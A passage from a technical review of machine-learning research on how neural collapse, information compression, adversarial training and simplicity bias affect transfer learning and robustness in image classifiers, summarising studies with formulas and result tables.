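- V on the source classes tended to rise, because a task with more classes is harder to learn
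- V on the unseen classes fell
- few-shot accuracy rose

This confirms that more source classes help. The networks with the tightest source classes were trained on the fewest classes and transferred worst, so the result does not show that tighter source classes help. Each added class presumably also brought its own images, so part of the benefit may come from more data.

Some results in the appendix are closer to those of the opposing camp. Smaller learning rates tended to tighten the source classes but loosen the unseen ones, and few-shot accuracy was generally worse. In runs with 64 source classes, few-shot accuracy peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, when V on the unseen classes was near its lowest. Both then got slightly worse. Galanti, György and Hutter attribute these effects to overfitting to the source classes, the same explanation that Kornblith and colleagues gave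 for tight features.

Comparing two of the datasets, CIFAR-FS and FC-100, gives a hint of how much the distance between tasks matters. Both divide the classes of CIFAR-100 into source and target sets. CIFAR-FS divides them at random, while FC-100 keeps related classes together, so that no target class has a close relative among the source classes. With the best training settings, five-shot accuracy was 82.9% on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100. Distance explains only part of this gap. The FC-100 target classes come from just four groups of related classes, so any five-class task includes at least two from the same group, which are harder to tell apart.

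### Geometric complexity

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, look for a property of the source network that would make both source and target classes tight. They propose geometric complexity, which measures how strongly the features f respond to small changes in the input x:

GC = E[ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² ]

Here ∇ₓf(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every colour value, and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. For example, a single feature f(x) = 3x has a geometric complexity of 9. The measure is closely related to the local smoothness that Yang and colleagues found was much greater after adversarial training.

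The link to tight classes is the Poincaré inequality, Var ≤ c·GC, where c depends on the data. It says that features which change slowly from one input to the next cannot vary much overall. From this, Munn and colleagues derive a bound for k equally common classes:

average V ≤ c·GC/(k − 1) · Σ 1/d²

The sum runs over pairs of classes, and d is the distance between the two class averages in each pair. Halving every feature divides GC by four, but it also divides every d² by four and leaves the bound unchanged. Low GC therefore helps only if the class averages stay apart.

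The bound is also weak because the Poincaré inequality covers all the classes together, so the variance it limits includes the distances between class averages. For ten classes at equal distances d, those distances alone add 0.45d² to the variance. Since c·GC must be at least this large, the bound on average V cannot fall below 2.25, even counting each pair only once. That is far too high to show that the classes are tight. The bound could be useful if the inequality also held within each class, with a much smaller c.

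The experiments give better support. On CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and a stronger penalty on large weights all reduced geometric complexity and tightened the classes. In the transfer experiments, the same three changes lowered complexity on the source task, tightened the unseen target classes and raised five-shot accuracy, both for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS and for a VGG-16 on mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. In the last stage, Munn and colleagues train only a new classifier on top of fixed features, although they call this fine-tuning.

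### When target classes combine source classes

Munn and colleagues can extend their bound to new classes only if the source labels are at least as fine as the target labels. Each target class must be an equal mixture of source classes, as "dog" would be if the source task covered every breed. The target class's average is then the midpoint of its source classes' averages, and collapse keeps such midpoints apart. They acknowledge that this condition on the labels is hard to check.

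The condition that target classes be mixtures of source classes rules out many of the cases in which tight classes do the most harm. For example, ImageNet's vehicle classes are broader than individual car models, so no mixture of ImageNet classes gives a particular car model. But the condition does not explain Munn and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-FS, where lower complexity helped even though the target classes are separate from the source classes and are not mixtures of them.

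Even when the condition holds, V can be large on the target classes after the source classes have collapsed. Suppose a fully collapsed network has 20 source classes, ten dog breeds and ten kinds of vehicle, and the target task is to tell dogs from vehicles. The features of each source class sit at one point, and all 20 points are the same distance apart, say √2. The dogs and the vehicles then each have a variance of 0.9, and the squared distance between their averages is 0.2. This makes V 4.5, although a linear classifier can separate dogs from vehicles perfectly.

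Which of these facts matters depends on the number of labelled examples. If the only labelled examples are one spaniel and one bus, the nearest-average classifier recognises other spaniels and buses. Images from the other 18 source classes are equally far from both examples, so the classifier can only guess, and its overall accuracy is 55%. With an equal number of labelled examples from all 20 source classes, it is always right.

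Full collapse causes the one-shot failure because it places poodles as far from spaniels as from buses. A network that kept the two breeds closer together would do better.

### Variation along the direction of a decision

V is high in this example because it includes variation that doesn't affect the classification. When the class averages are known, choosing the nearer one depends only on an image's position along the line between them. All the dog breeds have the same position on that line, so differences between breeds cause no errors.

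In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) study a measure that counts only the relevant variation:

Ṽ = (variance of the class along the line between the averages) / (distance between the averages)²

For the dogs and vehicles, Ṽ is zero. When the averages are known, the chance of mistaking one class for the other is at most 4Ṽ. No smaller multiple of Ṽ would be a valid bound for every distribution with the same averages and variances.

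With few labelled examples, errors in the estimated averages add terms to the bound. These terms depend on variation in all directions and shrink as the number of examples grows, so total variation matters more when labels are scarce, as in the one-shot case above.

Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds of self-supervised network on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs, using the labels only to measure the result. Directional variation (Ṽ) fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125, while V fell only modestly. Across that final range, the 4Ṽ limit on error runs from about 12% to 50%, and 50% is no better than guessing between two classes.

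Small directional variation also limits how much tasks can interfere. The researchers prove that, for two unrelated tasks with balanced classes, the directions separating each task's classes must be nearly at right angles. If each task has two classes, the gaps are equal and Ṽ is 0.01, the angle must be at least 78°. A network can thus use one direction to tell animals from vehicles and another to tell large things from small ones.

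The two views are easier to reconcile because training can remove variation along the direction that separates two source classes without removing the differences that a later task needs. It does harm when it also reduces variation along the other directions, as in the earlier example where tightening the source classes reduced the difference in size. These experiments used self-supervised networks, which are not trained with labels that encourage them to remove within-class variation, so the results do not show how often ordinary supervised training preserves variation along the other directions.

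### Collapse on training images and on new images

Hui and colleagues dispute the second step of the argument, that tight classes on the training images carry over to new ones. Under their strict definition of collapse, within-class variation must vanish with unlimited training on a fixed set of images. If every new image had to land on the point for its correct class, a network trained on only ten images would have to give every image the best possible label, which is impossible. A weaker requirement is that each new image land on any one of the class points, but they found that real networks do not meet this either.

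Part of this dispute is about what counts as collapse, and both sets of measurements can be correct. Galanti, György and Hutter show that V falls on new images during training, but in their theory the remaining gap vanishes only as the number of training images grows. Hui and colleagues do not count this as collapse, because the variation stays above zero for any fixed training set.

A stronger objection is that tightness on training images can be a poor guide to tightness on new ones. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10. With more images, the classes became tighter on test images but looser on training images, at least for the training time they used. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier experiments that found collapse even in networks trained on random labels, where there is nothing general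 to learn.

Hui and colleagues found that saved versions of a network transferred worse when their classes were tighter, but they tested transfer from coarse labels to fine ones, the reverse of Munn and colleagues' condition. One network learned to tell odd digits from even ones and then to recognise all ten digits. Another learned to tell animals from objects and then to recognise eight CIFAR-10 classes.

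Hui and colleagues found this harm even though they fine-tuned all the weights instead of keeping the features fixed. In the comparison of loss functions, by contrast, fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences. The tighter versions had also trained for longer, so tightness may not be the only cause. The second task also had few training images, 500 for the digits and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, which made fine-tuning less likely to repair the features.

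### Less collapse on the source, more on the target

In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the tightness of both source and target classes, using Papyan and colleagues' measure of within-class variation. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation and adversarial training, then fitted linear classifiers to the fixed features for other datasets.

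Networks with tighter classes on CIFAR-10, one of the four target datasets, transferred better to all four. The same pattern appeared across public ImageNet networks and across the layers of a single network. On the source classes, however, looser classes went with better transfer, up to a point. In one experiment the benefit stopped when the measure of within-class variation reached about 1.0, while in another it continued beyond 2.0. There must be some limit, because an untrained network has plenty of within-class variation but poor features.

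The target result is partly true by definition. Tight, well-separated target classes are easy for a linear classifier to tell apart, so measuring tightness and separation is close to measuring whether the features suit the task. The measurement can still help in choosing between networks, but it does not show how to train a source network that will produce tight target classes. Li and colleagues also found a weaker link when they measured tightness on the same dataset as accuracy than when they always measured it on CIFAR-10.

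They then tried to tighten the target classes directly. Their method fine-tunes one layer, which holds about 7% of the weights, and adds a shortcut from that layer to the classifier. The table shows results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 on two target datasets.

| Training on the target task | Aircraft: variation | Aircraft: accuracy | Pets: variation | Pets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 19.84 | 44.83% | 1.49 | 90.89% |
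| One layer | 2.71 | 71.98% | 0.56 | 91.95% |
| One layer with shortcut | 1.23 | 72.57% | 0.39 | 92.07% |
| All weights | 0.25 | 83.52% | 0.12 | 86.25% |

On Aircraft, tighter classes consistently accompanied higher accuracy. On Pets, fine-tuning all the weights produced the tightest classes but the lowest accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning can overfit when target data are scarce, which would explain this result. The measure of tightness uses training images, so it can improve while performance on new images gets worse, as Hui and colleagues argue.

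Other work also suggests that tightening target classes helps only up to a point. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, Lafrance (2026) trains a small network to pull frozen features towards a collapsed arrangement for the target task. Training stops early because the final classifier can still use some of the remaining variation. Where the stopping rule took effect, it improved accuracy slightly, by about 0.4 points, over training for the full 200 epochs.

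### How much collapse occurs in ordinary training

Arguments about full collapse matter less if ordinary training stops well short of it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tracked within-class variation while adapting already trained networks to four tasks, using a ResNet-50 for two image datasets and BERT, a language network, for two text datasets. Variation fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

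The choice of features may explain part of this. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features for the ResNet-50, 49 times the usual 2,048, which suggests they used the network's output before it averages over a 7 × 7 grid of image positions. If so, their measure also counts differences in where an object appears, most of which the averaging would remove. The BERT figures also seem to include separate features for every position in the text.

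The experiments also covered only the adaptation stage, on tasks with two or three classes. They provide little evidence about how far classes collapse when a network first learns ImageNet. But the ImageNet networks in the comparison of loss functions had not fully collapsed either, so for most networks the practical question is whether somewhat tighter classes help or hurt.

### Which disagreements are real

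Most of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different classes:

| Experiment | Classes measured | Relation of target to source | Training on the target | Tighter classes went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues, different losses | Source | Mostly different or finer classes | Linear classifier, full data | Worse transfer |
| Hui and colleagues | Source | Finer classes | All weights | Worse transfer |
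| Li and colleagues | Source | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Linear classifier, full data | Worse transfer, up to a point |
| *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, learning rates | Source | Random split | Few-shot | Worse transfer |
| The same experiment | Target | Random split | Few-shot | Better transfer |
| Munn and colleagues | Target | Random split for CIFAR-FS | Few-shot | Better transfer |
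| Li and colleagues | Target | Several datasets | Linear classifier, full data | Better transfer |

The split in the table has more to do with task distance than with how much data a test provides. When the target labels are finer than the source labels, tightening the source classes can erase the differences that the target labels depend on. When the source and target classes come from one pool, what separates the source classes is more likely to separate the target classes too. Few-shot tests put more weight on total variation than tests with plenty of data, but this does not explain the split, because in both kinds of test tight target classes help and tight source classes sometimes transfer worse.

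The choice of classes does not explain why Galanti, György and Hutter found that larger learning rates tended to loosen the source classes, while Munn and colleagues found that larger rates tightened them. The two studies used different networks and datasets, and perhaps different ranges of learning rates. Both found that larger learning rates tightened the target classes and improved few-shot accuracy. Since larger rates helped transfer whether the source classes tightened or loosened, the tightness of the source classes is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

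Smoother features could instead explain Munn and colleagues' results, but learning rate and batch size affect much else in training. Kornblith and colleagues' temperature experiments isolate tightness better, and in them, networks with tighter source classes transferred worse. Those tests used full target datasets, many with finer classes than ImageNet. Testing the same networks on randomly held-out classes, with only a few examples of each, would show whether tightening the source classes can help by itself.

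## The view that both costs come from discarding information

Once a network can predict its source labels, training does little to preserve any other information about the input. Losing that information might explain both costs. The features would transfer badly because they lack what the target task needs, and the network would be easy to fool because an attacker could change parts of the image that don't affect its answer.

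### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input X and its features Z, it is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about it in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z.

Suppose there are four equally common inputs: large animals, small animals, large vehicles and small vehicles. Identifying one takes 2 bits, one for kind and one for size. If the source task is to tell animals from vehicles, the label Y contains only the bit for kind.

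The information bottleneck is a theory by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek of what good features are. It looks for features that minimise

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

The first term penalises information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the balance between them. With β = 3, the options compare as follows:

| Features record | I(X; Z) | I(Z; Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
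| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind and size | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Kind only | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best features leave out size, so a later classifier that needed size could only guess.

The ordinary training loss has no term that penalises a network for keeping information about its input. Supporters of the theory argue that networks compress their inputs anyway, in a long second phase that begins after they have learned to predict the labels. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports both phases in the pre-training of large language models.

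### Changing an image without changing its scores

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to robustness. It distinguishes errors of sensitivity, in which the network's output changes although a person would still see the same class, from errors of invariance, in which the output stays the same although a person would now see a different class. Ordinary adversarial perturbations cause errors of sensitivity.

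One of their examples uses points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. A classifier that computes a point's length from only the first 99 coordinates is right on almost every random point. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the last coordinate, which doesn't affect the classifier's answer.

To look for such errors in image classifiers, the researchers built an invertible network, whose calculations can run backwards from output to image. Its final layer therefore contains all the information in the image. That layer consists of the logits, z_s, and the remaining numbers, z_n, which the classifier ignores. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

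Jacobsen and colleagues then combined z_s from one image with z_n from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the image that supplied z_n, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the image that supplied z_s. They got approximately the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one image until its logits matched those of another.

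Any network that reduces an image to 1,000 numbers must map many different inputs to the same numbers. Surprisingly, these inputs include realistic pictures of other classes. However, the experiment does not limit the size of the change, so it does not measure robust accuracy. Without a limit, the same picture can also count as an error of invariance relative to the image that supplied the logits, or as an error of sensitivity relative to the image it resembles.

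### Why cross-entropy allows these errors

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Because their network keeps all the information in the image, the chain rule of mutual information gives

I(Y; X) = I(Y; z_s) + I(Y; z_n | z_s)

The last term measures how much information the ignored numbers, z_n, add about the label beyond what the logits provide. Cross-entropy training raises the first term. When the logits fully identify the label, the last term is zero and training cannot raise the first term further, but z_n alone may still be enough to identify the label.

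The shiftMNIST test adds one pixel to each MNIST training image, and the pixel's position identifies the digit. Either the pixel or the digit's shape then supplies all of the roughly 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. A network that discards the shape and uses only the pixel can fit the training data perfectly, but it fails when the pixel is missing.

Their modified loss adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from z_n. The main network learns to make this classifier fail while keeping its own logits accurate. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. They prove that if z_n ends up with no information about the label, the logits keep all the label information that survives a change in the data. The proof assumes that the change does not make z_n more informative about the label, and that knowing z_n does not make the logits more informative about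 the label than they are alone.

The table gives error rates for the same invertible architecture with each loss.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, using the logits | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| MNIST, using only the ignored numbers | 0.34% | 27.70% |
| Pixel gave away the digit in training, absent in the test | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Background texture gave away the digit in training, random in the test | 73.71% | 59.99% |

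After ordinary training, the ignored numbers were slightly better than the logits for identifying digits. The network had therefore kept the information, but its classifier did not use it.

The modified loss fixes only part of the problem. A classifier using the ignored numbers is still right 72% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, those numbers must still hold at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits, so the theorem's condition is far from satisfied. But the modified loss did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST images, which shows that accuracy does not require these errors of invariance.

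### When robust training causes errors of invariance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that robust training on MNIST increased errors of invariance. If ignoring useful information were the general cause of fragility, robust training should have reduced these errors too.

They tried to turn 100 test digits into other digits within a perturbation budget. For each one, a program rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest match, and moved the test image's pixels towards it. Forty people then labelled the results. The labellers saw a different digit in 21 of the images with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, and in 37 with a budget of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the larger budget, and 88% of those changed class.

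On the images that had changed class at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the human labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never agreed with them. These figures come from only 21 images, but in a wider set of networks, agreement with people also fell as the training budget rose.

One certified network came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test set correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as correct even when the image has been changed into a different digit.

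Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to the norm used to measure changes to an image. Pixel distance matches human perception poorly, so a perturbation budget large enough to include harmless changes can also include changes that alter the image's true class. Such changes are possible on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, even though the dataset passes Yang and colleagues' separation test at that budget, so passing the test does not rule them out.

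Such networks can still score well on the standard test because MNIST contains patterns that are more robust than the true class. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict an 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4, but does not define an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, though networks trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

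These budgets are more than nine times the usual 8/255, but the harm also appeared in networks trained with budgets below 0.1. Reducing sensitivity errors can evidently increase invariance errors, so a single remedy for "discarded information" may not fix both.

### Transfer that rises and then falls

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*, use the information bottleneck to explain poor transfer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and examined its features after every epoch. Discriminability is how well the features separate the source classes. They measured it on test images by checking how often an image's nearest neighbour had the same label and how well automatically formed clusters matched the classes. They measured transferability by testing the fixed features on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other datasets of everyday objects.

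Discriminability kept improving, while transfer accuracy usually peaked in the middle of training and then fell. The same pattern appeared with four architectures and six target datasets. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the fall, because error on source test images did not rise.

Cui and colleagues also estimated mutual information, using a small network that learns to tell matching pairs of images and features from mismatched ones. On the source data, information about the labels rose quickly, and information about the input then fell slowly. On the target data, information about both the input and the labels declined late in training, which they call over-compression.

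Their remedy adds a contrastive loss to cross-entropy:

L = −log( exp(t_i · v_i) / Σ_j exp(t_i · v_j) )

Here t_i is the network's current features for image i, and v_j is a stored set of features for image j. The loss is low when t_i matches the stored features of the same image better than those of any other image. It therefore favors features that differ between images, even images with the same label. The stored features come from a continually updated memory in the first stage of training, and from the network saved at the end of that stage in the second.

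The table shows accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with and without the contrastive loss and AutoAugment.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds, fixed features | Aircraft, fixed features | Birds, fine-tuned | Aircraft, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 62.5% | 27.8% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrastive | 76.4% | 63.7% | 28.2% | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| AutoAugment | 76.8% | 64.8% | 31.2% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
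| Both | 77.2% | 66.1% | 32.1% | 83.5% | 85.6% |

Source and target accuracy rise together, so at least part of the conflict is avoidable. But with fixed features, the contrastive loss helps less than AutoAugment does. Its gains are also larger after fine-tuning. This is odd if its main benefit is to prevent over-compressed final features, because fine-tuning removed nearly all the harm from tight classes in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. The contrastive loss may also be improving the network's earlier layers.

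### What a fall in measured information means

The mutual information curves are harder to interpret than they look. In an ordinary network, the features are a fixed function of the input. Dividing a number by 1,000 loses no information, because multiplying by 1,000 restores it. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that, for several common kinds of network, the true I(X; Z) is infinite if the inputs are continuous and a constant independent of the weights if the inputs come from a finite dataset.

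ResNets are not among these kinds, because they set negative numbers to zero, which can lose information. But on a finite dataset, the true mutual information stays constant as long as no two images have exactly the same features. A measured decline may therefore be weak evidence about the true value. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) warns that where the true value is infinite, an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information itself.

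According to Goldfeld and colleagues, earlier studies had actually measured clustering. They added a little noise inside a network, which makes mutual information finite and meaningful, and found that mutual information fell as features of the same class moved together. They also found that compression was not necessary for accuracy. A small network that compressed its inputs reached 97% test accuracy, while a version with a regulariser that prevented clustering reached 98%.

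Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turn the link with clustering into a bound. They rescale the features to a maximum length of 1 and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If V is the average within-class variance of the rescaled features, then

I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

The left side is the information about the input beyond the label, measured here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When classes are tight, little of this information remains after the noise is added. Sakamoto and Sato also prove that, under certain conditions, classes can keep tightening long after the network has fitted its training data, and that the delay grows as the penalty on large weights gets weaker. This fits the late fall in transfer that Cui and colleagues saw, although Sakamoto and Sato set out to explain late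 improvements in source accuracy.

In the earlier example of animals and vehicles, with noise of 0.2, features at an angle θ of 45° give almost the full bit about size. At 10°, they give only 0.4 bits about size, just under the bound of 0.54, but still give almost the full bit about kind. If the noise were 0.01, the features at 10° would still reveal size almost perfectly.

How much information a network has "lost" thus depends on the assumed noise. The bound also implies that over-compression is largely the same thing as tightly clustered classes, so Cui and colleagues' curves add little independent evidence that over-compression is a separate cause.

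### Adversarial training as a limit on sensitivity

Adversarially trained networks pose a puzzle for the information view. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted one image until its features were close to those of a second image. The result still looked like the first image when they used an ordinary ResNet-50, but resembled the second when they used an adversarially trained one. This worked even for images from classes outside the training set. The robust network's features are therefore nearly invertible, meaning that a search can recover an approximate picture from them, yet the network is less accurate on its source task.

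Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, try to explain how both can be true. They treat the features as slightly random and ask how much a small change δ in the input alters their distribution. The answer is approximately ½ δᵀSδ, where S is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the features are in each direction. The worst change of length ε gives

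(ε² / 2) · λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S. Adversarial training therefore acts as a penalty on sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

Random noise of the same length penalises only the average sensitivity over all directions. If the features were sensitive to changes in only one of a CIFAR image's 3,072 directions, random noise would penalise that sensitivity 1/3,072 as much as adversarial training does.

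Lower Fisher information means less effective information, which Terzi and colleagues define as what the features would still reveal about the input if noise were added to the network's weights. The noise is largest where it matters least for the source task. For example, suppose a feature is a multiple of one input number and the noise is comparatively small. Halving the multiple cuts the Fisher information to a quarter and removes about one bit of effective information. Without the noise, though, the input number is as easy to recover as before.

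On this account, a robust network's features can contain details that its classifier hardly uses. But being able to nearly reconstruct an image from those features is weak evidence that they contain *more* than ordinary features. The reconstruction starts from one image and searches for changes that make its features match those of the target image. In an ordinary network, a tiny perturbation can move the features almost anywhere, so the search can stop at a near-copy of the starting image. In a robust network, the search has to change the visible content. The difference in reconstructions might therefore reflect only the smoothness of the robust network.

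*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a study of attacks that reconstruct training images from a trained network. Defences against these attacks did not reduce a standard measure of how strongly the network's features depend on its inputs. The network's reliance on non-robust features explained the protection better.

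### Gains on distant tasks and losses on near ones

Terzi and colleagues predicted that robust features would help most when the target task differs greatly from the source. They compared an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with one trained under an l2 budget of 3. For each target, they retrained the final classifier and the batch normalisation layer before it, which is slightly more flexible than fixed-feature transfer.

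| Target | Robust network | Ordinary network | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 76.90% | 50.46% | +26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 84.72% | +9.1 |
| MNIST | 98.03% | 93.91% | +4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 90.09% | 86.38% | +3.7 |
| Flowers | 93.15% | 95.48% | −2.3 |
| Cars | 40.47% | 50.12% | −9.7 |
| Indoor scenes | 63.06% | 72.84% | −9.8 |
| Birds | 35.91% | 53.58% | −17.7 |
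| Dogs | 66.25% | 88.39% | −22.1 |

The robust network's advantage tended to grow with a computed distance between the source and target datasets. The robust network trailed the ordinary one most on Dogs, whose pictures come from ImageNet itself. Which network did better also depended on the direction of transfer. The robust network scored higher from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (44.92% to 35.76%), but the ordinary one scored higher from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (80.18% to 74.47%). Terzi and colleagues suggest that when the target task is more complex than the source, robust features keep details that ordinary training would discard.

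The losses on near tasks may come partly from using a single, fairly large budget, since Salman and colleagues' best robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones on all 12 of their target tasks.

A further comparison tests whether ordinary training really destroys the information. Terzi and colleagues moved ResNet-50 networks from CIFAR-100 to SVHN and retrained progressively more of the weights:

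| Retrained part | Robust network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier and the last batch normalisation layer | 70.61% | 55.60% |
| Final classifier and all batch normalisation layers | 91.34% | 91.12% |
| All weights | 96.63% | 96.60% |

Batch normalisation layers mainly rescale and shift the numbers that other layers compute. Retraining them cut the gap from 15 points to 0.2. This suggests that the ordinary network's earlier layers still responded to most of what distinguishes one house number from another, and its final features merely gave this information too little weight. But retraining so many layers can also create new features, so the test is not conclusive.

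### Information in the features and information the classifier uses

Terzi and colleagues say that adversarial training reduces information and improves transfer. Jacobsen and colleagues blame failures on too little information, as do Cui and colleagues. These claims seem to conflict, but "information" means different things in them. It can mean everything that some method could recover from the features, or only what affects the classifier's answer.

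Jacobsen and colleagues' network kept all the information in its input, but its classifier used only part of it. Adversarial training makes a network's features less sensitive to small changes in the input, but the visible content can still be recovered from those features. A network can therefore use less information on the source task and still have features that suit a new task.

The same distinction, between a network's final decision and its feature layers, reconciles the findings of Tramèr and colleagues with those of Engstrom and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues found that robust networks gave the same answer to altered digits that people put in different classes, but they point out that their argument applies only to the final decision. Engstrom and colleagues found that robust features distinguished visibly different pictures that ordinary features confused.

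This removes the contradiction but weakens the proposal. Tightening the classes and training adversarially both reduce the information that survives noise, but the first usually harms transfer to different tasks, while the second often helps it. The amount of information therefore cannot explain both effects. Transfer must also depend on which information remains and how easily a new classifier can use it.

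A mathematical model shows why the amount is not enough. Stiles and Wornell (2026), in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, compare two ways to spend a limited number of bits on an input with many independent directions. A specialist spends them all on a few directions, while a generalist spreads them evenly. In one of their examples there are 16 directions, the specialist covers four, and each target task depends 60% on those four. With R bits, the share of the relevant variance that remains unknown is

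- specialist: 0.6 · 2^(−R/2) + 0.4
- generalist: 2^(−R/8)

At 4 bits, the specialist leaves 55% unknown and the generalist leaves 71%. At 16 bits, the specialist leaves 40% and the generalist 25%. The specialist can never get below 40% because it records nothing about the other 12 directions. So two sets of features with the same amount of information can differ greatly in their value for a new task, and which set is better depends on the number of bits available.

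Discarding information can also help. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) found that compressing pre-trained features improved results when the target dataset was small, but leaving them uncompressed worked best when it was large.

The proposal also explains poor transfer better than it explains ordinary adversarial examples. It plausibly accounts for poor transfer, because training on the source task does not reward a network for making other information easy to use. But ordinary adversarial examples exploit sensitivity to faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns help to predict the label, so a network that relies on them uses more information about the image and would be more robust if it ignored them.

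A shared cause would therefore have to involve which patterns a network learns to rely on. The training labels alone do not determine this. In Jacobsen and colleagues' test, the added pixel and the shape of the digit predicted the training labels equally well, but the networks relied heavily on the pixel.

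## The view that both costs come from relying on easily learned features

When several patterns predict the training labels, networks tend to use whichever is easiest to learn. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and it might explain why training for accuracy can reduce both robustness and transferability. If a network relies on one easy pattern, an attacker needs to disturb only that pattern. The network's features will also not help much with a task that depends on other patterns if they represent little besides the easy one.

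### Datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each input feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone.

In one dataset, each input has 50 numbers, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. The first number lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier using any one of them needs four thresholds.

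To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features between examples, so that those features no longer predicted the label. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on the network's predictions, but shuffling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance. Several kinds of network behaved this way, and one used none of its 249 complex features. The networks could have learned the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature.

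An image version joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, pairing zeros with automobiles in one class and ones with trucks in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits, and swapping in random CIFAR-10 pictures did not change their accuracy. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, can tell these automobiles from trucks 95.4% of the time when there is no digit.

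Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on the source task. In another dataset, the simple feature is right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature is always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. In the findings that the proposal is meant to explain, by contrast, source accuracy rises as robustness or transfer falls.

### Why training stops at the simple feature

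Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs in a smaller example. One input is +1 or −1 and matches the label. A second falls into one of three bands, at −1, 0 and 1, whose labels alternate, so it also predicts the label perfectly. The remaining inputs are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent from small random weights, a network with one hidden layer classifies almost every example correctly. Its weights on the first input are roughly √d times as large as those on the second, where d is the number of inputs.

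A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the middle band belongs to one class and the two outer bands, equally common, belong to the other. The product of the label and the first input is always 1, but the average product for the banded input is zero because the outer bands cancel. Early gradient steps depend mostly on these averages, so they increase the model's reliance on the first input only. Soon that input alone brings the loss close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient for learning the banded input.

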